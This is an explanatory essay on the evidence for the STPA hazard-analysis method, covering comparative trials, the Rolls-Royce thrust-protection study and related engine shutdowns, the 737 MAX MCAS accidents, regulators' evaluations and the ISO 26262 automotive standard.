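Their timings don't fit the handbook's claim that STPA is much cheaper. STPA was much faster in the cooling-system trial, though, taking at most 32 hours against 120 for HAZOP. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the aerospace company L3Harris also reported that STPA found relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. But how long an analysis takes depends on how much of the system it covers and in how much detail, and only the Stuttgart experiment gave every method the same systems, training and time limit.

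### Trials without a clear winner

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, carried out an FMEA of a car's forward-collision avoidance system and compared it with an STPA analysis of the same system from an earlier study. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

This is plausible for a system of that kind. An analyst using FMEA can list "sends no braking command" as a controller failure, and an analyst using STPA will list the same omission as an unsafe control action. The methods differ more when the danger comes from a combination of things that each look harmless, as with the two pumps and the range of the flow sensors. The overlap also grows if FMEA analysts count any wrong software behaviour as a failure. The study is limited, as case studies usually are, because it covers one system and did not test which method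 would find an accident hidden from the analysts.

In Australia, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues worked with people from the mining industry to compare four methods (*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*). They held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine participants, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting, and a remotely controlled coal-processing plant. Participants tried STPA and two traditional methods, HAZID (a structured discussion of what might go wrong) and FMECA (a form of FMEA that also ranks the failures). They also tried Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), a method for identifying how people might actually approach a task, for instance by guessing, copying others or putting it off.

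No method was effective alone across all three cases. Participants found HAZID easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats, and SAfER was the most effective overall. Hassall and colleagues considered STPA suited to the narrower job of searching a control system's design in detail for gaps. They suggested combining parts of the methods in a hybrid that begins with a diagram of people and machines like the one in STPA. For new systems, the hybrid continues with an FMECA built around control actions.

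The workshops put STPA at a disadvantage. It came last that day, at 2:15 p.m., after the participants had already discussed the same system three times, and they had only 75 minutes for both the introduction and the analysis. The workshops measured success largely by the participants' own opinions, which nobody checked against a known accident. Hassall, who was on the team, had also helped to develop SAfER, the method that did best. STPA likewise had one of its developers on the team in the cooling-system trial.

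Nuclear engineers have also moved towards combining STPA with other methods. In its research on digital controls, EPRI compared STPA with FTA, FMEA, HAZOP and one other method, and concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a procedure, with EPRI's support, that combines STPA with fault trees. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) used STPA on a backup cooling system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant, as part of the plant's probability-based assessment.

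### How much depends on the analyst

A method is more useful if different people get the same results from it. Thomas reports that every STPA team in the cooling-system trial found the flaw, whether the team had one member or more than four, and whether it worked for half an hour or eight hours. That consistency is impressive, but it covers a single flaw and doesn't show that the teams' full lists of scenarios matched.

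In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA and two other methods that treat accidents as a product of the whole system. They measured reliability by whether the same analyst reached the same results a second time, and validity by how well an analyst's full set of results matched a reference set. They scored the results using signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as correct findings. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant difference between them.

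Using more analysts may be part of the remedy. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, studied one of the other methods in that comparison. Individual analysts did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analysts' results. Experts who reviewed the false alarms thought some might be credible risks, so a reference set can be incomplete. These results may not hold for STPA, but its developers already recommend working in teams with different kinds of expertise.

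Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA project should have an expert facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large and successful STPA projects, and that success is limited without one. L3Harris also found it difficult to train people effectively without experienced instructors. In the cooling-system trial, however, some teams had extra training instead of a facilitator and still found the flaw. Perhaps a small system needs less guidance than a whole aircraft. Requiring an expert also makes STPA harder to test, because its supporters can blame any poor result on a lack of skill. To prevent this, they would need to say beforehand how much training is enough and accept the results of anyone who has had it.

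### Who runs the trials and what they count

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in STPA. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, ran the cooling-system trial and is the first author of the FAA report that cites it. He also led the US nuclear regulator's study of the method, *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021). Developers who test their own method choose the systems, train the teams and decide what counts as a success, and each choice can affect the outcome. Their involvement is partly unavoidable, since at first only the developers of a new method know it well, and it doesn't make their findings wrong.

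Published cases are also more likely to be successes. Thomas and Van Houdt's appendix summarises 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation, and none reports that STPA did worse than another method. Most were presented at workshops on STAMP and STPA, which engineers who tried the method and gave it up have little reason to attend. Thomas and Van Houdt note that the full use of STPA is impossible to measure because nobody has to disclose when they use it or what they find. Failed attempts can go unreported for the same reason.

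Most of the trials count findings, which gives a trivial scenario the same weight as a fatal one. Kim's subsea study, for example, set aside about a quarter of its scenarios as much less critical. Counting also favours any method that has analysts answer more questions. To test the "superset" claim, researchers would have to match the two methods' lists item by item, and look as hard for causes found only with the older method as for those found only with STPA.

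None of these trials measured accidents avoided. Where accidents are rare, researchers would need to compare many similar plants or aircraft, some analysed with STPA and some without, over years of operation. A more practical test is to hide a real event from the analysts and see whether they predict it. Researchers did this in the cooling-system trial and later with an aircraft engine control that had already passed two years of flight testing.

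## Aircraft makers try STPA on real designs, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 Dewalt and Skaves, of the FAA, recommended trying STPA on a real certification project to gather facts about it. More than ten years later, the regulators who took part in Thomas and Van Houdt's evaluation still recommended pilot projects. Meanwhile, aircraft and engine makers had begun to use the method, often on designs that had already passed the standard process. Rolls-Royce's study of an engine control is the most telling of these cases, because similar systems later shut down both engines of aircraft in service.

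### A guard against runaway thrust

An engine that sticks at high thrust regardless of how the pilots move the levers can push an aircraft off the runway. The FAA used to accept that a crew would notice the problem and deal with it. After an accident to a Saudi Arabian Airlines Boeing 737-200 in 1997, engineering studies showed that crews might not manage this in some aircraft, and engineers worked on automatic protection. Brown, Fung and colleagues (2003) sought a patent on one such system, built around the engine's electronic control unit, in *Thrust Control Malfunction Accommodation System and Method*.

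vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, draw the control loop for a system of this type, which they call TCM, for thrust control malfunction. The pilots set a thrust level with their levers, and a digital controller runs the engine to match. TCM receives two numbers as feedback, the thrust the pilots have commanded and the thrust the engine is producing. It has one drastic control action, which is to shut the engine down. Its process model has to answer two questions: whether the aircraft is on the ground, and whether the engine is stuck at high thrust. If the answer to both is yes, it gives the command.

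The first of those questions is the one that the A320's software got wrong at Warsaw. A wrong answer there delayed the brakes, while a wrong answer here can cost the aircraft its engines. vanHoudt and Thomas list unsafe control actions of all four types, among them these:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | TCM does not shut down an engine stuck at high thrust during an abandoned take-off | The aircraft leaves the runway |
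| Given | TCM shuts down an engine in flight | Too little thrust to keep flying |
| Given | TCM shuts down a healthy engine during landing, when the crew needs reverse thrust | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| Mistimed | TCM shuts down a stuck engine too late, when the aircraft is already too fast to abandon the take-off | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| Wrong duration | TCM keeps commanding the shutdown after the problem has gone, when the crew needs to restart | Either of the above |

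The first and second rows conflict, as the two constraints on the A320's reversers did. A system that quickly shuts down a stuck engine will also quickly shut down a healthy one that looks stuck.

To explain the second row, vanHoudt and Thomas suppose that TCM wrongly registers the aircraft as on the ground and the engine as stuck. The second mistake requires feedback that shows high actual thrust and low commanded thrust. They then ask how TCM could receive such feedback with nothing broken. One possibility is that the engine is still slowing down. If a pilot pushes the levers up and quickly pulls them back, a jet engine briefly keeps producing high thrust after the command has dropped, which gives the same two readings as a stuck engine.

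### What Rolls-Royce found

Rolls-Royce applied STPA to a thrust protection system for a large aircraft that had already gone through the standard safety assessment, independent reviews, approvals and two years of flight testing. Fletcher presented the work at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2014. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the analysis found a potentially catastrophic *common-mode failure*, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards that engineers had assumed were independent. The failure involved the engine, its controls, the sensors and the surrounding conditions. The design broke the regulators' rule on single failures, and the engineers had to change both the design and its requirements. The analysis also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several more late changes.

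The common-mode failure is the more surprising of these results. STPA's supporters usually stress accidents in which nothing breaks, but this was a single failure with wide effects, which FMEA and fault trees are supposed to catch and had missed.

Any capable team might have found something new on a second look, whatever method it used, and Rolls-Royce did not repeat the standard assessment to check. Thomas and Van Houdt partly address this objection. They report that when other organisations later used the same control system as a test case, teams with ordinary STPA training consistently found the common-mode failure, while teams following the standard process overlooked it. They do not say how many teams took part, and the source they cite is a talk by Thomas.

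### Two shutdowns, possibly three

Makers of other aircraft developed protection systems for the same purpose without using STPA, and the FAA approved them. It did so partly because it believed that the control logic would respond correctly to certain discrepancies and that the makers had taken every practicable precaution. Thomas and Van Houdt cite an exemption the agency granted in May 2017 and point out that the Rolls-Royce study had contradicted both assumptions years earlier.

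Two of the approved systems then each shut down both engines of an aircraft, in 2016 and 2018 according to vanHoudt and Thomas. The first event caused only delays and received little publicity, and Thomas and Van Houdt say it led to no preventive measures. In the second, the aircraft landed but was stranded on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed.

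Neither account names the aircraft or cites a report by an accident investigation authority. For the second event, Thomas and Van Houdt refer to a 2019 bulletin from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association. The public event that fits best is All Nippon Airways (ANA) flight 985, a Boeing 787-8 with 118 people on board, which landed at Osaka's Itami airport on 17 January 2019. The magazine FLYING reported that both of its Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines shut down as the pilots tried to use reverse thrust. The aircraft rolled to a stop about 8,000 feet down the runway and was towed to the gate about 40 minutes later.

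ANA concluded that neither engine had failed, according to Aviation Week's *ANA*. A forum thread, *ANA 787 Engines shutdown during landing*, reproduces the airline's statement that a safeguard system had "activated properly" on both engines. If so, the system met its specification but removed all the aircraft's thrust, nearly a textbook case of a part that is reliable but unsafe. The crew at Osaka had enough runway left to coast to a stop.

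The timing of the thrust reversers likely triggered the shutdown. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* linked it to a Boeing bulletin, which warned that deploying the reversers too early could set off the protection system. Maninthebar and ManaAdaSystem (2019), two users of a pilots' forum, discussed the same bulletin three days after the landing, and one of them quoted a fuller description from an aviation website. According to that description, the danger arose if pilots selected full reverse before the aircraft had switched to its ground mode and then quickly cancelled it. The engines would still be slowing down when the protection system began to compare their thrust with the new, lower command.

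The bulletin also makes the identification less certain. According to the website, it was already in circulation when the Osaka aircraft landed. Thomas and Van Houdt say that nothing was done after the first event and that a safety bulletin followed the second. If Osaka was the second event, one of these accounts is wrong. Alternatively, the second event may have happened in 2018, which would fit the date Thomas and Van Houdt give, and Boeing may have issued its bulletin in response, which would make Osaka a third event. In that case, a written warning to pilots and maintenance crews failed to prevent another shutdown. That would be consistent with Leveson's view of training and procedures, which she puts at the bottom of her scale of controls. A forum post quoting a website is weak evidence for either explanation.

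### How close the prediction came

Thomas and Van Houdt write that the engines shut down "in exactly the way STPA predicted". According to them, the prediction and the events involved the same unsafe control actions, missing requirements, unexpected pilot actions, and gaps in manuals and procedures. They also say that the responses after the second event, which included new procedures, new requirements and a software change, matched solutions the STPA analysis had produced years earlier.

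The order of events supports their claim. Fletcher spoke two years before the first shutdown, so hindsight cannot have shaped the original analysis. Regulators later analysed systems of this type as part of their own evaluation of STPA, without knowing about the shutdowns, and identified three design flaws. In one, a combination of two failures causes the software to shut down both engines. In another, a single failure is enough. In the third, nothing fails, but three systems interact so that both engines shut down if a pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. The third flaw is very close to the sequence in Boeing's bulletin, and this match is the easiest part of the claim for an outsider to check.

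The word "exactly" is harder to justify. The Rolls-Royce study examined a different system from the ones that shut down, so it can only have predicted a kind of flaw that other designs might share. Thomas himself made the comparison between prediction and event, and the FAA report cites his talk for it. The study also listed more than 30 causes, and a longer list is more likely to include something that resembles a later event. Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many of the other causes have appeared in similar systems. The worst outcome in the analysis was a shutdown in flight, whereas the Osaka aircraft was already on the runway.

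If the Osaka landing was one of the events, it raises the question of what Rolls-Royce did with the study's findings, since the company had sponsored the study and also made the engines that stopped. Different teams or suppliers may have written the two sets of control logic, or the engineers on one project may never have received the findings from the other.

On balance, the case is good evidence, and the strongest of its kind from aviation, that STPA led people to a real and dangerous mechanism that standard assessment had missed, before it caused trouble. Publishing the 2014 scenarios next to the investigators' findings would show whether the two match as exactly as reported.

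### A test system that had already been used

The evidence from other manufacturers is weaker. Most of it comes from talks by the companies' own engineers at the MIT workshops, and Thomas and Van Houdt summarise each talk in a few lines. The companies chose what to present and could leave out anything that STPA found or missed.

Boeing's engineers described one of the more concrete cases in 2022. Boeing had a system that started *Dutch roll*, a motion in which an aircraft's nose swings from side to side while its wings rock, so that test pilots could study it. The system moved the flight control surfaces without input from the pilot. Boeing had already used it in similar tests, but the company's chief pilot asked the team to prove that they had thought of "all the ways this thing can go wrong".

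The team applied STPA and found many scenarios that nobody had considered. Some would change the settings for the frequency at which the system moved the controls. Others involved inputs the system would mishandle, pilots interacting with it in unexpected ways, or disagreement between critical signals. The engineers responded with software updates, new procedures and extra checks, and Boeing's safety review board accepted the results.

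Previous use had shown only that the system worked under the conditions of the earlier tests. The team also reported that colleagues who had wondered why a system with a good record needed further analysis changed their attitude. But STPA cannot guarantee a complete list of scenarios, so it could not provide the proof the chief pilot had asked for. The team also believed that no other method would have caught these scenarios, but this is untested, because the summary mentions no second team that looked for them in another way.

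An earlier Boeing talk, in 2019, made broader claims in less detail. Engineers had tried STPA on a limited range of commercial and military products. On a new aircraft still in development, they found flaws that the standard techniques had missed in flight management, avionics, the flight control computers and the actuators that move the control surfaces. Thomas and Van Houdt do not describe the flaws or their severity.

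### Findings that did not fit the forms

Bell, a helicopter maker, ran into a different problem while developing a future rotorcraft that could fly with or without a pilot. According to its 2022 talk, the company used STPA alongside the standard civil and military processes and planned to copy any new findings into the existing analyses. Some findings could not be copied. The engineers knew about an unsafe behaviour but could not express it in an FHA, because the standard process allows only certain types of cause.

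The thrust protection system shows how this could happen. An FHA might have a row for "both engines shut down during landing" with a severity rating. It has no natural place to explain that the pilot moves the levers quickly, the aircraft switches to ground mode, and the software correctly applies its rule to an engine that is still slowing down. An engineer could write this in a comments column, but the probability limit that comes with the severity rating wouldn't apply to anything, because no part fails.

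Bell's experience goes further than the trials in which FHA missed scenarios, because Bell's engineers already had the answer. The summary gives no examples, so it is hard to judge whether a more flexible reading of the FHA rules would have solved the problem. Conversely, General Dynamics Mission Systems had reported in 2017 that STPA could satisfy the requirements of an FHA, including identifying functions and classifying severity. Bell kept the older processes and found STPA most useful where a design was still immature or had complex interactions. One of its engineers was still working with MIT two years later, when Thomas, Rose and Cummins (2024) presented an analysis of a helicopter's autopilot.

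If a finding does not fit the standard documents, a manufacturer needs the regulator's consent to submit something else. Aviation rules let a company show that it has met a requirement either by following a recognised standard or by proposing an *alternative means of compliance*. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, proposed one in 2017 for the security of a flight management system, the computer that handles an aircraft's route. With several Brazilian research institutions, it used a version of STPA for security and proposed the result in place of the process in the industry's airworthiness security standard. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the proposal was successful, but do not say which authority accepted it or on what conditions.

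Security was a natural place to start because a false position signal can cause the same error in a flight management system whether it comes from a broken receiver or an attacker. Analysts can therefore use the same control structure and unsafe control actions for faults and attacks, and add deliberate interference when they build the scenarios. Probabilities are also less useful for attacks than for worn parts, because attackers choose when to act.

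By 2020 Embraer's engineers had been using STPA for nine years, including on the smoke control and air management systems of its aircraft. On the smoke control system they used it alongside the standard methods and found extra scenarios, as well as hidden assumptions about how people would behave. But an Embraer speaker argued in 2018 that, despite one success in security, the industry still had to persuade certification authorities to accept STPA for safety, either as a complement to the standard methods or as a substitute for them.

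L3Harris had a similar experience internally. Its engineers recognised the benefits of STPA, but the sixfold increase in the rate of finding hazards that the company reported in 2020 did not persuade its managers. They were reluctant to push for a change while the government had no rules, policy or guidance on STPA. The reported increase also doesn't mean that a complete analysis took a sixth of the time.

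The managers' caution was commercially reasonable. A manufacturer that adopts STPA still has to produce the standard analyses, and anything new it finds may lengthen certification. The regulators in Thomas and Van Houdt's evaluation acknowledged that a company whose new method uncovers new weaknesses has little reason to share them. Managers were waiting for guidance from the regulators, who said they had been waiting for industry to submit such results before building up experience of their own.

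## The 737 MAX accidents and the regulators' evaluation, from 2018

While aircraft makers and regulators waited for each other to act on STPA, two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The second crash led to a worldwide grounding of 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators later discussed the accidents when they judged whether STPA would do better than their existing methods.

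### What the software commanded

The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. Boeing wanted to correct this for two reasons, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), which investigated the first crash. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

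MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Its main feedback was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the fuselage to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle exceeded a threshold.

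Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS repeated its command. KNKT traces this design to an assumption that pilots would fully rebalance the aircraft each time. If they didn't, the next command would start with the aircraft already out of balance.

On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally interrupts any automatic stabiliser movement that would push the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled this familiar defence whenever MCAS was active.

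In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was MCAS commanding the nose down when the aircraft was not close to a stall. The cause was flawed feedback, because the software followed its rule but received a wrong reading. Both accidents began with a faulty sensor signal, so they are not pure examples of harm occurring while every part worked, unlike the Warsaw overrun.

### Three flights with the same fault

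Engineers in Denpasar fitted a replacement vane to the Lion Air aircraft the day before the accident, and it read about 21 degrees too high. A test after fitting should have revealed an error of that size, but KNKT could not establish that the test had succeeded. The photographs an engineer offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the captain that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain concluded that he had a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. He reconnected the motor a few minutes later, and the movements returned almost at once. He disconnected it again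 and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes flight 610 the next morning. The first automatic movement lasted ten seconds. The crew countered it with the trim switches, and another followed five seconds later. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every command but did not fully reverse the last few.

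On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one's. The captain countered only part of the first MCAS command, so the aircraft was still out of balance after he fully countered the second. The crew then used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the motor they needed to raise the nose. Trimming by hand did not work, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up movements, which suggests that they had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS commanded the nose down again.

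### What the crews and the airline knew

MCAS was not in the flight manual or crew training before the first accident, as Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash* reported from the Indonesian findings. The Lion Air crews' mental model of the aircraft therefore left out a controller acting on the same stabiliser as they were.

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 also lacked an alert that Boeing had meant to provide on every MAX, warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error limited the alert to aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. The alert would have pointed to the sensor, but it might not have saved the flight, because the checklist for it gave pilots no action to take.

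Staff on the ground also received incomplete feedback. The captain of the flight from Denpasar reported faulty speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but did not tell the engineers about the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineers flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft. The duty manager received a similar message and took it for an everyday technical problem. KNKT considers the flight a serious incident that required an investigation.

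On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots. It described the repeated nose-down movements that a false reading could cause, and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Four months later the Ethiopian crew used the switches, but only after MCAS had put the aircraft out of balance.

### What the safety assessment assumed

During development, Boeing rated uncommanded MCAS movement "major" in its functional hazard assessment (FHA), the second lowest of four severity levels. The rules required an FMEA and a fault tree only for the two higher levels, so Boeing did not produce a fault tree for this hazard.

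The rating depended on how pilots would react. NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions, which were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance:

| Assumption about the pilots | What happened |
|---|---|
| They would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls | The stick shaker and warnings about speed and altitude competed for attention, and no crew began the runaway stabiliser procedure at once |
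| They would need no exceptional skill or strength | On the flight from Denpasar, the first officer found the column too heavy to hold back |
| They would trim away the extra force immediately | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first command |
| They would follow the procedures they had memorised | One captain did so after three commands, while on flight 610 MCAS remained active to the end |

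Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a false sensor reading, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that the real fault set off. The simulated movement also stopped at 0.6 degrees, the limit for MCAS at high speed. In 2016 Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the limit was 2.5 degrees. It reassessed the hazard and kept the same rating, but KNKT found that Boeing had never simulated the larger movement. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to counter each movement.

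### Whether STPA would have caught it

An analyst using STPA would probably have written down the unsafe control action early, since it is the MCAS command given at the wrong time in flight. The analyst would then ask what could cause MCAS to give the command wrongly, which leads to its one sensor, and why pilots might not counter it, which leads to the warnings that the same sensor triggers.

However, Boeing's FHA had also identified uncommanded movement. An FMEA of the angle-of-attack sensor could have traced the effects of a false reading on both MCAS and the cockpit warnings, which is what FMEA was designed to do. The standard process failed mainly because it let a severity rating, based on untested assumptions about how pilots would react, determine how much analysis to do. STPA has no such cut-off, and it treats pilots as controllers whose decisions need explaining. This is an advantage,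 but analysts who shared Boeing's confidence in quick reactions could still have dismissed the scenario.

The investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named repeated MCAS commands, triggered by a false reading, as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The bureau left out the American investigators' comments on its draft, so NTSB (2022) published them separately. NTSB (2023) added further comments and repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some participants thought pilot performance had contributed more than the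 design.

The Indonesian report named nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, rather than a single cause, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). When the FAA reviewed Boeing's changes before the MAX returned to service, the first two safety issues it listed were the single sensor and the repeated commands (FAA, 2021).

In 2019 the NTSB urged the FAA to develop better tools for checking assumptions about pilots' reactions. It pointed out that a joint study by the FAA and industry had called for improvement in 2002. The recommendation did not name STPA or any other method.

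### Regulators try the method themselves

The FAA had included STPA in yearly internal classes since 2017. Thomas and Van Houdt summarise the opinions of about 70 staff who attended three of these classes. The third class, in Seattle after the MAX accidents, was longer and had about 30 participants, including staff from the office that certifies aircraft. All three groups reported that the FAA would benefit from STPA, but their written comments were more mixed. One participant did not see how an oversight body would use the method directly, and another wrote that "the management is a big issue".

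The FAA then sponsored the evaluation that Thomas and Van Houdt published in July 2024. About 20 experts took part, from the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Brazil's civil aviation agency (ANAC), the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

Early participants wrote down the questions an evaluation should answer. The group then learned STPA in meetings and workshops, and applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard process. They compared their results with the accepted assessments. The organisers did not reveal which problems had appeared in service until the comparison was finished.

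Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws in design, requirements and operations that independent teams using standard methods had overlooked. In the closing survey, all participants said that STPA was better at exposing assumptions about people and automation, and that it added value to current practice. At least two-thirds of those who answered favoured STPA on every question, including whether it would catch the MAX's automation and human problems more reliably than current methods.

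One participant's main lesson was that a certified system can behave unsafely while working as intended. Another noted that a good analysis needs many people. Participants recommended more training, official guidance and pilot projects, and a few wanted regulators to start requiring STPA results.

### How much the evaluation shows

The hands-on projects are the stronger part of the evidence because the participants did not know about the problems in service. But Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many participants found each flaw, or how many known flaws the participants missed. They also had no comparison group of regulators who spent the same time re-examining the systems with an FHA and a fault tree. As in the Rolls-Royce study, some of the benefit may therefore come from examining the systems a second time.

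The survey measured the opinions of people who had just taken a course in the method. They also answered the MAX question with hindsight, having discussed the design flaws and how Boeing and the FAA had missed them. That discussion ran over time, and some participants who missed part of it were still asked the question. The majority's view is informed professional judgment, not a test of STPA on the MAX. Thomas and Van Houdt mention that some regulators and industry groups had used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses before they received the investigators' findings. This would be better evidence, but the report gives no details of those analyses.

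The authors were not neutral either. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and the report lists Van Houdt as one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA. The participants gave their own views rather than their agencies', and a notice at the front states that the report is not FAA policy.

Nobody applied STPA to a full certification project, so the evaluation did not show whether the method would save time and money there, as several participants expected, or add work. A full project would also need trained people and an expert facilitator, and the FAA was short of both. Its staff had too little practice to know what makes an STPA analysis good. The agency also had no instructions for companies that wanted to submit an analysis, and it lacked adequate criteria for reviewing one.

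### Why companies keep findings to themselves

The participants also told Thomas and Van Houdt about a problem with incentives. A manufacturer that voluntarily uses STPA may discover that two working systems can interact dangerously. If it tells the regulator, it invites questions that may delay certification. A competitor that used only the required methods and missed the equivalent flaw in its own aircraft faces no such questions.

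A company can still correct the flaw quietly and make its own aircraft safer. But regulators then learn nothing about the hazard or the method, so they cannot warn other manufacturers or gain the experience they need to write guidance. Without guidance, companies have even less reason to submit their results. The participants concluded that waiting for industry to come forward was too restrictive.

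This account comes from the regulators, and nobody has measured how often companies withhold such findings. Exceptions include Embraer's security proposal and the Boeing engineers' public talks, but the caution of L3Harris's managers fits the regulators' account.

The participants suggested several solutions. In pilot projects, companies would agree to use STPA and discuss the results openly with the authorities. Regulators could also apply STPA themselves when reviewing an ordinary submission, to decide what to ask. This would not depend on companies volunteering their findings, but it would require expertise that the FAA does not yet have. Making STPA compulsory would remove the advantage a company gains by not looking for hazards. But a company that wanted few findings could still do a superficial analysis, and an inexperienced reviewer might not notice.

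### STPA in aviation guidance

ICAO has done the most to describe STPA to the industry as a whole. Its *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), which its Safety Management Panel wrote to support safety experts, calls STPA a valuable complement to traditional techniques, "if not an alternative". It recommends the method for planning and design, but considers it poorly suited to quick decisions during operations. Very small organisations may struggle with the workload, so the panel advises them to pool their resources. It also warns that STPA does not quantify risks, and that analysts may find it hard to model how front-line workers adapt to changing conditions.

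The guidance says that STPA models nonlinear and emergent behaviour, but it also lists a failure to address "dynamic, non-linear behaviours" among STPA's limitations. It states that nobody questions the validity and reliability of the results, although Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found both to be only weak to moderate in their tests. It supports the regulators' account of disclosure, saying that more and more established aerospace companies have adopted STAMP but generally do not publicise it.

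Standards bodies have worked on STPA separately. SAE's document on STPA for civil aircraft, AIR6913, is an Aerospace Information Report, which provides information but sets no requirements. ASTM International, another standards body, was preparing its own STPA standard at the time of the FAA evaluation, and one participant wanted it completed and released. Another participant wanted STPA added to a recognised standard so that companies could use the results to show they had met the regulations.

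Regulators have used the method without formally recognising it for certification. Thomas and Van Houdt report that EASA has applied it to aviation projects and rule-making. After the MAX accidents, Congress commissioned work from the US National Academy of Sciences on whether the FAA was identifying new risks to airlines, and the Academy used STAMP and STPA in that work. Staff in the evaluation recommended that the FAA choose a suitable project and analyse it with a joint team from the agency and industry, led by an expert facilitator. The results would inform official decisions on rules and policy.

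## Carmakers and driving automation, from the 2010s

Boeing's safety rating for MCAS depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Car engineers routinely make similar assumptions about drivers, because their main safety standard, ISO 26262, requires them to rate every hazard partly by how well the driver could cope with it. Those ratings become harder to defend as software takes over the driving. The standard also doesn't cover hazards that arise without a malfunction, and some engineers turned to STPA to find them.

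### Hazards with and without a malfunction

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 26262 in November 2011. The standard covers the *functional safety* of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from their malfunctions. Early in a project, engineers carry out a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA). They combine each hazard with driving situations, such as a loss of steering at high speed in heavy traffic, and rate each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, and exposure, which is how often the situation arises, from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, for situations that people can generally control, to C3, for those difficult or impossible to control.

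The three ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. ISO gives the levels in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers if none is zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only normal quality management. If engineers assume that drivers can cope one step better, the hazard drops by one level.

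A car can also cause harm without any malfunction. Its cameras and software might work as specified and still miss a motorcycle riding between two lanes. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so missing the motorcycle would not count as one. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues argued that a safe product must also be free of hazards when nothing malfunctions, and proposed STPA as a way to find such hazards.

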